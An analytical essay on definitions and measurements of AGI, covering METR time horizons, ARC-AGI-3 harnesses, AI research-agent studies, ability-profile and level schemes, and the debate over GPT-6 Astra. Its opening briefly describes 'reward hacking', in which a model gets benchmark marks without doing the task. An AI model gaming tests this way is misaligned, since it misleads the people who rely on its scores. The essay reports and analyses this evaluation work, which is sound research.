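Automatic marking can also be too lenient, since code that no colleague would accept may still pass every test. METR again largely concedes the point. Its staff check suspicious runs for "reward hacking", in which a model gets the marks without doing the task, but in its own follow-up work, success rates dropped substantially when scoring was holistic rather than automatic.

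The gap could be very large. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates on METR's scale with data OpenAI and Google had released about their internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For the best models of September 2026, the estimate was 26.7 hours, while OpenAI's central figure works out at about 12 minutes. The ratios are rough because Naam did not have METR horizons for all these models and inferred them from a different index of ability. Staff may also have given the AI some impossible tasks, an objection Naam discusses. Even if the true ratio were a third of Naam's, METR's scale would be a poor guide to what an employee could safely delegate.

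METR also has few long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the best models' horizons rose from about one hour to four in 2025, a range in which METR had just 14 tasks. METR (2026) enlarged the set that January, but it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the others. The resulting horizon figures are very uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Opus 4.6's 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Kwa says an earlier model's horizon, published as 4 hours 49 minutes, might really be 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

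Kwa's defence is that the trend matters more than any one model's figure. The tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000, so getting some lengths wrong by a factor of two hardly changes the doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested this by adding the uncertainty in the human times to METR's analysis. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error in the human times moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may also have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which could still bias the trend.

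This defence works for someone extrapolating a trend, but a forecasting question depends on whether one model passes a threshold. If a question required a 50% horizon of eight hours, Opus 4.6's interval would extend both above and below it. The 80% horizon is even less certain. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR overstates the 80% horizon about tenfold, because tasks that take people equally long can vary greatly in difficulty for an AI.

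The task length that a criterion requires also matters. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Raising the required length from 3 minutes to 30 would therefore delay the qualifying date much less than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

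### Games without instructions

METR's tasks are new to the model, but most are of a familiar kind, since models are trained on enormous amounts of code. ARC-AGI-3 tests learning more directly, using abstract, turn-based games without instructions. The agent has to learn how each game works by trying actions, guess what counts as winning, and plan how to achieve it.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the organisation set the human standard for its benchmark. It tested the games on about 500 members of the public, who were not selected for skill at puzzles, and people could solve all the games. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who finished. Counting actions measures how much experience a player needed, which a pass-or-fail score would miss.

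GPT-6 Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from two harnesses that carry different information between requests. A language model retains nothing from one request to the next unless the harness sends it again. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses the record when it grows too long.

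The gap was widest at Astra's "low" reasoning setting, where it scored 17.5% with the standard harness and 98.0% with the adapter. With reasoning effort set to "none", it still scored 96.7% with the adapter. Astra could evidently understand the games, and most of its failures in the standard harness seem to come from losing track of what it had already worked out. It used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels when it ran at its highest setting with its memory preserved. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to keep separating people from machines.

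"The system" could mean the model with either setup, but not the model alone, because a model cannot play without a harness. ARC Prize uses the two scores to measure different things. The standard harness is for comparing models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to succeed under them. The adapter is for measuring what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it.

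The higher score seems better for deciding whether a capable system exists. The people who set the baseline remembered their own reasoning from one move to the next, and the adapter contains no information about any game. The standard harness is closer to testing a person who forgets everything each minute except what is in a notebook, and nobody would test a human that way.

But a criterion that accepted every harness would be too permissive, since someone could write a harness that contained the solutions. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness that let it write and execute code. In a maze game with guards, Astra built separate programs to find paths, handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. It wrote these tools itself, so they are arguably part of its ability, though the human players had no such help. A workable criterion might allow memory and general tools but forbid rules,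 maps or hints written for the task.

ARC Prize does not regard the result as AGI, because the games are closed puzzles with fixed rules. Astra learned within a game, but the scores also do not show whether it would play that game any better a month later.

### Research with no answer key

Research projects are among the most open-ended digital tasks, and two recent studies gave real ones to AI agents. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) gave an agent the data and code from each of five leading AI conference papers, but not the method the paper proposed. The agent had to come up with its own ideas, run experiments and try to beat the human result. They found that an agent based on GPT-5 was capable of much more than it did reliably. Because the papers were already published, a newer model might know the missing methods from its training data. Any test built on published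 research risks this kind of contamination.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, avoided contamination by using two still unpublished papers, one on the personas that language models can adopt and the other on detecting changes in the data given to a certain kind of model. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 got each paper's research question, $3,000 of model use, computing time for experiments, internet access and eventually six days. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

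Both papers failed clearly, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6, but the engineering succeeded. The agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and fixed almost every technical fault they met, including repeated crashes on four rented machines. Nine of the eleven collaborators who had predicted the outcome of this part had expected the agent to get stuck in errors it could not resolve.

The agents struggled to recover from a bad idea. The personas agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, based on small experiments, and never fundamentally changed course. They could get reviews from other AI tools and from a copy of the model acting as a referee. The referee never recommended acceptance, and the reviews raised many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents responded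 by adding caveats. They finished with more than half their budget for model use unspent.

An agent can recover well from a mistake that produces an error message but badly from one that produces only a disappointing result. A criterion that requires an agent to recover from its mistakes would have to specify which kind it covers.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work and had their own preferred answers to the questions. But they were confident in their verdicts, and another run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness reproduced nearly all the same failures. A stronger reason for caution is that these models all came before GPT-6 Astra, and the results may not hold for it.

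### A possible criterion

A question writer who wanted to include long-horizon agency could add a criterion along these lines:

- The system receives written briefs for five unpublished software projects. Three skilled professionals have completed each project from the same brief, in a median time of at least 40 hours.
- It works on an ordinary computer with internet access and a spending limit. The harness may store notes and run programs but may contain nothing written for these projects, and no person helps after the start.
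- Each brief recommends an approach that works at first and fails later, with no error message to show that it has failed.
- Three experts, who do not know whether a person or a machine did the work, each use the results for a week. A majority must accept at least four of the five.
- The system then gets a second job on one of the finished projects, and must do it in fewer steps than a fresh copy that has never seen the project.

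A week of professional programming would fit the strong question, whose tasks need only be possible for some humans, but not the weak question, because a typical graduate would not find it easy.

A 2023 chatbot would fail at once. GPT-4 in a chat window could not run a program or see the resulting errors, so a person would have had to copy text back and forth, which the criterion forbids. Even with a good harness, GPT-4 would almost certainly still have failed, because a 40-hour project is 600 times its four-minute horizon. On a curve with a steepness of 1, its chance of finishing one such project is about 1 in 600.

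GPT-6 Astra comes much closer to passing. If its 50% horizon is 40 hours and the five results are independent, it has about a 19% chance of completing at least four projects. To be more likely than not to pass, an agent needs about a 69% chance on each project, which on the same curve corresponds to a 50% horizon of about 87 hours. The third and fifth conditions could make the test harder. An agent like the ones Kirgis and colleagues studied might stay with the failing approach and add a note about its limitations. The second job should be easier if the harness has kept useful notes.

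The choice of project length and success rate can move the qualifying date by years. The table assumes a definition of AGI whose only other requirement is the weak question's score in SAT mathematics, and it counts GPT-4 as having met that in 2023. It uses METR's time horizons as a stand-in for the projects.

| Added agency requirement | First year in which a listed model qualifies |
|---|---|
| None | 2023 (GPT-4) |
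| 50% success on 30-minute tasks | 2024 (o1) |
| 50% success on 5-hour tasks | 2025 (GPT-5.2) |
| 50% success on 40-hour tasks | 2026 (GPT-6 Astra) |
| 80% success on 40-hour tasks | 2027, if the trend continues |

The last row assumes a steepness of 1, so the 50% horizon has to reach 160 hours. That is two doublings from Astra's figure, which would take about seven months at the recent rate or fourteen at the older one. If real projects are harder than METR's tasks by as much as Naam's figure for OpenAI suggests, the horizon would need five more doublings, which would add a year and a half even at the recent rate.

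Adding the same requirements to the full weak question would have less effect, because the last criterion to be met sets the date. If a committee accepted that the Montezuma run of September 2026 met the last of the existing criteria, a requirement for five-hour tasks would not change the date.

### The cost of judging it

Computing would probably cost far less than paying people. In an informal test, a researcher at METR (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6 to recreate a simplified version of the card game *Slay the Spire* as a text program, which the researcher thought would take a person two to eight weeks. The model used about $20 worth of tokens (the units of text that developers charge for), and the result was mostly playable. Timing three professionals on each of five 40-hour projects would take 600 hours, or $60,000 at $100 an hour. Once a candidate has seen the projects, they are no longer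 secret, so the next candidate may need a new set.

Judging the work is also slow. The METR researcher played the game for about two hours in March 2026 and found a number of missing or broken features. A closer look in July turned up problems that had not been obvious the first time. The researcher's impression is that AI work often looks good at first but worse on longer examination, whereas a first look at a person's work is more informative. The draft criterion therefore includes a week of use, which may still be too short.

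Experts will also disagree about borderline work. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers. The committees reached different decisions on about a quarter of them. With a pass mark of four projects in five, one disputed project could determine whether a system counts as AGI.

All this is hard to reconcile with Metaculus' preference for questions that its staff can resolve in about fifteen minutes. A question could require a published METR horizon above a stated length, which staff could check in that time. But its resolution would then depend on estimates with wide intervals, measured on clean tasks, and on which models METR chooses to test. In mid-2026 METR's page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models with no published horizon, so the first system to exceed the required length might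 never get a score.

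## Graded definitions: ability profiles, levels and paid work

A list of pass marks gives only a yes or no, so a system that meets three of the weak question's four criteria counts the same as one that meets none. Some researchers instead define AGI by degree, using a machine's separate abilities, its rank among people or the share of jobs it could do. These definitions give more information about systems that fall short, but none of them could settle a bet as written.

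### Ten abilities and a percentage

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that at least matches the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It bases its measure of this on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human intelligence. Psychologists built the theory by giving people many different tests and using factor analysis to find which results rise and fall together. People who do well on one vocabulary test usually do well on another, so both tests probably draw on the same ability. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as memory below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom.

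The psychologist Kevin McGrew, a co-author of the AGI definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, had earlier listed 16 broad abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that the definition drops six physical or sensory ones. These include smell, touch and coordination, and were left out because Hendrycks and colleagues want to measure the mind and not its "actuators or sensors".

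They arrange the rest into ten abilities worth 10% each, and a total of 100% means AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
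| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

The storage tests cover things people do without thinking, such as recalling the name of someone they met yesterday or applying a formatting rule that colleagues agreed on earlier in the week. Both models scored zero on them. They also scored zero on avoiding made-up facts, which is worth four of the ten points for retrieval.

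GPT-4's zero for visual processing conflicts with Mollick's tally, which credited the model with meeting the weak question's SAT criterion. That criterion requires reading the exam from pictures of the pages, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that GPT-4 could not perceive images at all.

Hendrycks and colleagues' website lists scores for only these two models, and nobody seems to have published an official score for a later one. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) gives GPT-5 a score of 58%, presumably from an earlier version of the Hendrycks paper.

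The definition is a set of task descriptions rather than a fixed dataset, so anyone can calculate a score, and it is harder for a developer to train on the test. But two graders can reach different totals for the same model, and Hendrycks and colleagues leave readers to decide whose grading is reasonable.

### How an average hides a zero

Suppose one system gets full marks on nine abilities and none on a tenth, memory storage, while another gets 90% on every ability. Both total 90%, even though the first could not retain what it learned on the job from one day to the next. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* objects that adding the scores treats the abilities as independent, so strength in one can make up for having none of another.

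One alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. The all-rounder still gets 90%, but GPT-5 and the system without storage both get zero. However, this average is too sensitive to small changes near zero. If GPT-5 earned just one of the ten points for storage, its geometric mean would jump from 0% to 49%, while its ordinary total would rise from 57% to 58%. Neither change seems a good description of a model that has started to remember a little.

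Hendrycks and colleagues raise the problem themselves, using the same example of a 90% system with amnesia, and recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total. Their definition also limits the problem, because only a score of 100% counts as AGI and a system with a zero in any ability can't reach it. As with a Metaculus question, the date on which a system qualifies depends on the last ability to reach the required level. The average misleads only people who take 90% to mean that a system is almost AGI.

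Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, and say other choices could be reasonable. The table recalculates both models' totals under some alternative weights. The last column shows when a straight line through the two totals, plotted by release date, would reach 100%. The models were released 29 months apart.

| Weights | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Line reaches 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
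| 10% for each ability | 27% | 57% | Early 2029 |
| 20% each for knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, with the rest split equally | 41% | 74% | Mid-2027 |
| 20% for memory storage, with the rest split equally | 24% | 51% | Early 2030 |
| Nothing for speed, with the rest split equally | 27% | 60% | Mid-2028 |

The dates are worthless as forecasts because they rest on only two data points and the storage score was zero at both. But they show how much an extrapolation of the total depends on the weights, since the earliest and latest dates in the table are about two and a half years apart. The weights don't affect when a system actually reaches 100%, as long as every ability has a nonzero weight.

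Some of the smaller weights are hard to defend. Planning is worth 1%, the same as moving a mouse pointer quickly and half as much as calculus.

### Human tests for machines

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits this approach with fixing its ten abilities in advance, based on a theory that psychologists developed for other reasons. A developer therefore can't pick the abilities its model is good at. The weights, the adapted tests and the choice of who certifies a result came later, and were not protected from this kind of selection.

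A more basic problem is that the theory may not apply to machines. Researchers used factor analysis to find which abilities go together in people. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories, a combination that would be very rare in people without a neurological disorder. If abilities cluster differently in machines, a test that measures a broad ability in people may measure something much narrower in a model. The ten headings could still be a useful checklist, but a good score under one of them would support fewer conclusions about untested tasks.

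A system can seem to have an ability when it is using a strength to cover for a weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". For example, a model with a very large working memory can reread a whole project each time instead of remembering it. They regard this as inefficient and say it fails when a task needs weeks of accumulated experience. They would presumably be just as wary of a harness that saves notes, but would accept a module that keeps adjusting the network itself as the model learns.

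Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind disagree. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), they propose testing the whole system with its built-in tools, because a bare model is increasingly hard to separate out and isn't what people use. They concede that this is a little like saying a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. Testing the whole system seems right for a forecaster who wants to know what it can do. The contortion argument is still a good reason to run the memory tests over weeks, when Hendrycks and colleagues expect the workarounds to fail.

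Burnell and colleagues also use ten headings, but different ones. Eight are basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. They would measure speed separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections.

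They would give the same unpublished tasks to the AI and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The AI would get ten percentiles and no total, so there would be no weights to argue over. They argue that earlier efforts, including that of Hendrycks and colleagues, lack robust comparisons with people. Their scheme has not yet produced a score for any real system. They say that attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition lack good tests, and that they are working with academics to build them.

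### Levels of AGI

The 2026 scheme builds on Levels of AGI, an earlier scheme from the same company that Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Position*. They drew on the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars. Each system gets a performance level and a breadth, which is either narrow or general.

| Level | Standard | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
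| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's early language program | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

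A general system's level is the one it reaches on most cognitive tasks, so excelling at a few doesn't raise it. In September 2023 ChatGPT was competent at short essays and simple coding, but Morris and colleagues rated it Emerging overall because it was weaker at most other things, such as mathematics and getting facts right.

The scheme helps resolve some disputes over the word "AGI", in which people who seemed to disagree about a fact were using the word for different levels. Two researchers had argued that the language models of 2023 were already AGI because they were so general. Morris and colleagues can agree that the models were general and put them at level 1. They put most other definitions of AGI at level 2 and OpenAI's at level 4.

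"Levels of AGI" does not require a system to perform physical tasks, partly for practical reasons. Most earlier definitions cover only cognitive tasks, and robots lag behind other AI, so a physical requirement would lower the rating of a system that was general in every other way. The paper accepts that a machine may need a body to learn some things about the world, but it treats this as a possible step in developing AGI, not as part of the definition. It does count physical ability as making a system more general.

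"Levels of AGI" requires metacognitive abilities, such as learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. The paper's reasoning is that no developer can prepare a system for every possible use, so a general system must be able to learn the skills it lacks.

The main weakness is that nobody can apply the levels strictly. Morris and colleagues do not name the tasks or specify what share of them a system must pass, except that it should be very high but probably not 100%. A system that reached the median on 92% of tasks would be Competent under a 90% rule but not under a 95% rule. They want testers to keep adding new tasks, which would help against contamination and Goodhart's law but would prevent forecasters from knowing in advance what the test would contain.

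Another objection is that the scheme has only two settings for breadth. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticise this and propose five grades of generality, based on the number and variety of tasks a system has mastered. Their paper, *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), adds that generality alone would not transform society, since a technology also has to keep improving, spread through the economy and lead to further inventions. More grades would help to describe systems that can do a dozen things but not a thousand, though they would also create more borderline cases.

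### Who is the human in "human-level"?

"Better than half of people" can be a demanding standard, depending on which people and how many abilities are compared. Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, which presumably means lawyers for legal work and programmers for programming. A Competent AGI would therefore be about as good as a typical lawyer at law, a typical programmer at programming and a typical composer at composing, a range of ability that no person comes close to.

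Burnell and colleagues compare systems with ordinary adults, which makes each comparison much easier to pass, but a system that beats the median in all ten faculties is still well above a typical person. If the faculties were independent, only about one person in a thousand (0.5^10) would be above the median in every one. Abilities tend to be correlated, so the real share is higher, but probably still a small minority.

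Hendrycks and colleagues try to avoid this by asking for skills that educated people frequently have, rather than everyone's combined skills. They concede that a person who scored 100% would be highly proficient, and that a college degree would not be enough. So all three groups would set "human-level" above nearly every human, though by different amounts. A forecaster who takes the term to mean a typical colleague will expect AGI too early under any of the three definitions.

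### Definitions by work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by the work it can do, which avoids having to choose a set of abilities. An AGI must be "highly autonomous" and beat people at most economically valuable work. Morris and colleagues like that this definition ignores how the machine does the work and has an obvious unit of measurement, money. They object that it misses parts of intelligence with no clear price, such as emotional intelligence and some kinds of creativity. It also seems to require that people use the system, though laws or ethical concerns might stop them from using a capable one.

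The word "most" is also ambiguous, because it could refer to a share of wages or of workers. Imagine an economy with 40 desk workers who each earn $100,000 and 60 manual workers who each earn $50,000. An AI that outperformed all the desk workers would cover 57% of wages but only 40% of workers, so it would be AGI only if "most" refers to wages. It is unclear whether OpenAI meant to include manual work, but Morris and colleagues suspect it did not, since the company closed its robotics division in 2021.

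The value of work also changes as machines take it over. If AI made bookkeeping nearly free, bookkeeping would shrink as a share of all wages, and work that AI could not do would make up more of the total value. An AI could therefore keep improving without ever being able to do "most" of the valuable work. Fixing the list of jobs and their wages at a particular date would solve this.

Profit is an even worse measure. Hendrycks and colleagues mention reports that OpenAI and Microsoft considered defining AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit, and point out that the iPhone has made billions without being intelligent.

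Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, had proposed a more careful version in 2005. His "employment test" requires AI programs to be able to do the jobs people are paid to do. Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* quotes his suggestion to measure progress by the fraction of jobs that machines can do acceptably, which makes the test graded, unlike the charter. The job titles in Nilsson's lecture slides include computer programmer, financial examiner, receptionist and housekeeping cleaner, so physical work counts.

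*What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit, explains that Nilsson first wanted machines to perform the jobs and then settled for the capability to automate them. One reason was that many current jobs will disappear anyway, as making buggy whips did. This change answers the objection about deployment, since a capable machine passes even if nobody uses it.

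In the 2005 article, as quoted in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012), Nilsson argued against building a special-purpose system for each job. He proposed aiming for an "educable" system that starts with limited built-in abilities and can be taught any of thousands of jobs. This requirement guards against cobbled-together systems better than the unified-system clause in the Metaculus questions, because it restricts how the system acquires its skills as well as how its parts fit together.

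To make the test usable, MIRI suggests a fixed list of important jobs with a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving tests for a commercial truck licence. It admits this is a little unfair, since probably no person could pass them all, although many unusually able people might if they had a whole lifetime to train for each. But vocational exams, like medical ones, test only part of what a job requires. A machine could pass the receptionist's exam and still be unable to remember a regular visitor. A month's trial in each job would give much better evidence, but thousands of trials would cost far more than any forecasting site could pay.

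### Every task or every occupation

Definitions based on work can also produce different forecasts even when they appear to mean the same thing. The clearest case is the 2023 survey for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, in which the forecasts for "every task" and "every occupation" were 69 years apart.

Adoption can't explain the gap, because the survey told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". Slow employers and protective laws should therefore not have affected their answers. The survey also told them to ignore occupations in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

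The order of the questions might have affected people's answers. Before the question about all occupations, they had to estimate dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. Someone who has just pictured a surgeon at work may find it harder to believe that machines will soon do everything. This is only a guess, but psychologists often find that vivid details change people's estimates.

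*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the same gap in an earlier survey of 352 machine-learning researchers, who put full automation of labour 122 years away, much later than machines doing every task. The forecast date for automating all occupations then moved 48 years earlier in a single year, from 2164 in the 2022 survey to 2116 in the next. Given such a large change, respondents probably didn't hold firm beliefs about the date.

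These dates are best treated as history. According to Todd, AI experts have since underestimated the pace of AI progress over the most recent 18 months. The AI Futures Project's newer poll for 2026 had a median of 2030, but it covered only cognitive tasks, so it cannot show whether the gap between tasks and occupations persists.

### Minimal AGI, full AGI and the 1911 test

DeepMind co-founders Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis define artificial general intelligence (AGI) differently. Legg suggested the phrase as a book title in 2001, without knowing that Mark Gubrud had used it in a 1997 paper. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* describes Legg's present scale. Minimal AGI is an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. Full AGI covers everything human minds have achieved, including new scientific theories and symphonies.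 Legg expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI.

Minimal AGI is close to what many people mean by "as smart as a person", but it doesn't specify which tasks or which people. Morris and colleagues, who include Legg, point out the same weakness in Legg's older definition.

Hassabis reserves the term AGI for a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. According to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, his proposed test for AGI is to train an AI only on knowledge available up to 1911, then see whether it could come up with general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein came up with in 1915.

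This test avoids contamination because the answer would not be in the training data, yet today's physicists could check the result immediately. It also tests whether a machine can invent a theory, which no exam in the Metaculus questions does.

Running this test would be difficult. Far less text survives from before 1911 than a modern model learns from, so a model might fail only because it had too little training data. Later knowledge could also leak in through a modern introduction to an old book or a wrongly dated scan. The prompt itself could give too much help, because Einstein had to decide that gravity was the problem worth working on, and an experimenter who asks for a new theory of gravity has already made that choice for the model.

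No existing model can take the test either, because all of them were trained on text about relativity. Unsolved problems are the nearest substitute, and AI has proved new theorems. But proving a theorem usually doesn't require changing the question, as Einstein had to, because someone has already stated it.

The test is also a poor minimum standard, because nearly everyone, including nearly all physicists, would fail it despite having general intelligence. Passing would be very strong evidence of one rare ability but would leave most ordinary abilities untested. The test makes more sense as one item in the full-range definition than as a replacement for it.

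### How much of the gap is definition?

In May 2026 Hassabis still broadly expected AGI around 2030, possibly in 2029, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026). Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that later in the year he expected it in two to three years, which means between the second half of 2028 and the second half of 2029. On 25 November Legg gave minimal AGI a 65% chance of arriving before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026).

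| Definition | Forecaster | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive tasks most people typically do | Legg, November 2026 | Before 2028 (65% chance) |
| Full range of human cognition | Hassabis, second half of 2026 | Second half of 2028 to second half of 2029 |
| Full range of human cognition | Legg, using the earlier gap of three to six years | About 2030 to 2033 |
| Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | Researchers, 2023 | 2047 (50% chance) |
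| Every occupation, better and more cheaply than workers | Researchers, 2023 | 2116 (50% chance) |

On the same definition of AGI, Legg's forecast is later than Hassabis's, although Legg's headline date is a year or two earlier. A 65% chance before 2028 implies a median in 2027 or earlier, and adding three to six years puts Legg's full AGI at about 2030 to 2033, at least a few months after Hassabis's latest date. Legg may have shortened that gap since the earlier interview, as Hassabis shortened the forecast for AGI. If it were now only a year or two, they would roughly agree.

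Moving from typical to full human cognition adds three to six years within one person's forecasts, and moving from tasks to occupations adds 69 years within one survey. The gap between Hassabis's date and the researchers' 2047 is harder to attribute. The survey included physical tasks and required machines to be cheaper than workers, and both conditions should make its date later. But its respondents also answered three years earlier, before most of the progress that experts went on to underestimate, so a good part of the gap probably comes from different expectations about AI rather than different definitions.

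Even if everyone agreed on a definition, the timing would remain very uncertain. Todd finds that when company leaders predicted something within six months, it usually took six to 18. If forecasts of two to three years slipped similarly, which is far from certain, Hassabis's AGI could arrive as late as 2035. That range is about as wide as the one Legg's two definitions produce.

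## GPT-6 Astra: one system, several verdicts

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Within four days, the company's president and the head of its main chip supplier had linked the model to the arrival of AGI, and critics had replied that neither had defined the term. The episode is a good test case because people applied many definitions to the same system at the same time, so differences between systems can't explain why their answers differed.

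### What Brockman and Huang said

OpenAI president Greg Brockman told reporters at the launch briefing that AGI was a "gray, fuzzy thing" but that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", as Siegler (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he said the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept". According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but leaves users to decide whether Astra qualifies.

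Brockman had been plainer in an interview recorded before the launch, which Thompson (2026) published as *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. AGI Society quotes one line from it: "For me personally, I do think we're there." According to a Chinese summary of the interview, 卜's *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型*, Brockman more cautiously thought that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI. This leaves open the possibility that Astra falls short of that threshold.

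Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, posted "AGI has arrived" on 6 September, crediting Astra and promising 400,000 more Nvidia chips, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, counts two earlier declarations by Huang. In one, on a podcast that March, he defined AGI as the ability to create a billion-dollar company. He did not mention this standard in the September post, and nobody has shown an AI meeting it.

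Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of AI hype, answered within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* also quotes him calling the post "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". But in a passage gleem quotes in the forum discussion *On Progress Toward AGI*, he calls Astra impressive and notes reports that it is "a genuine advance".

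Two Australian researchers made different objections in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales predicted that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney does not believe that Astra has achieved AGI, because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. Examples of Astra's failures would support Walsh's prediction but would not address Johnson's objection, and examples of its successes presumably would not change Johnson's mind.

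### A week later: which tests had Astra taken?

On 10 September, the AGI Society, which runs a research conference and a journal on AGI, compared Astra's results with the tests researchers had proposed. It concluded that no test of AGI is generally accepted, and sorted the evidence by whether it came from Astra or earlier models.

The direct evidence came from recent benchmarks. Besides its two scores on ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a system can operate a desktop computer. It scored 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, and, using tools, 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions in many subjects. OpenAI reported most of these figures itself.

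There was less evidence for the older and more famous proposals. The comparison lists only results from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and for the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must originate something that its designers cannot explain from its design. Astra had no direct evaluation on other proposed dimensions of general intelligence. For instance, nobody seems to have published an attempt by Astra at Wozniak's coffee test or at the Robot Student Test, in which a machine enrols at a university and earns a degree.

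Judging by earlier models, Astra can probably hold a fifteen-minute chat at least as well as GPT-5. But a newer model is not always better at seeming human, since its developer may have trained it to be more candid about being an AI.

Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI also announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model wrote the proof, and Astra then helped to formalise and verify it. AGI Society points out that abilities spread over several systems are not necessarily Astra's. The unified-system clause in the Metaculus questions uses the same reasoning, which matters here because Huang credited one named model.

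### Ten tasks and a pass mark of eight

Marcus's reply to Huang referred to a list of ten tasks. Marcus had drawn it up with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, for a bet about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. In shortened form, the tasks are:

1. Watch a new film, follow the plot and know when to laugh.
2. Read a new novel and answer questions about the characters that go beyond the literal text.
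3. Write short biographies and obituaries without making things up.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description or by talking to a non-expert.
7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books with little or no human involvement.
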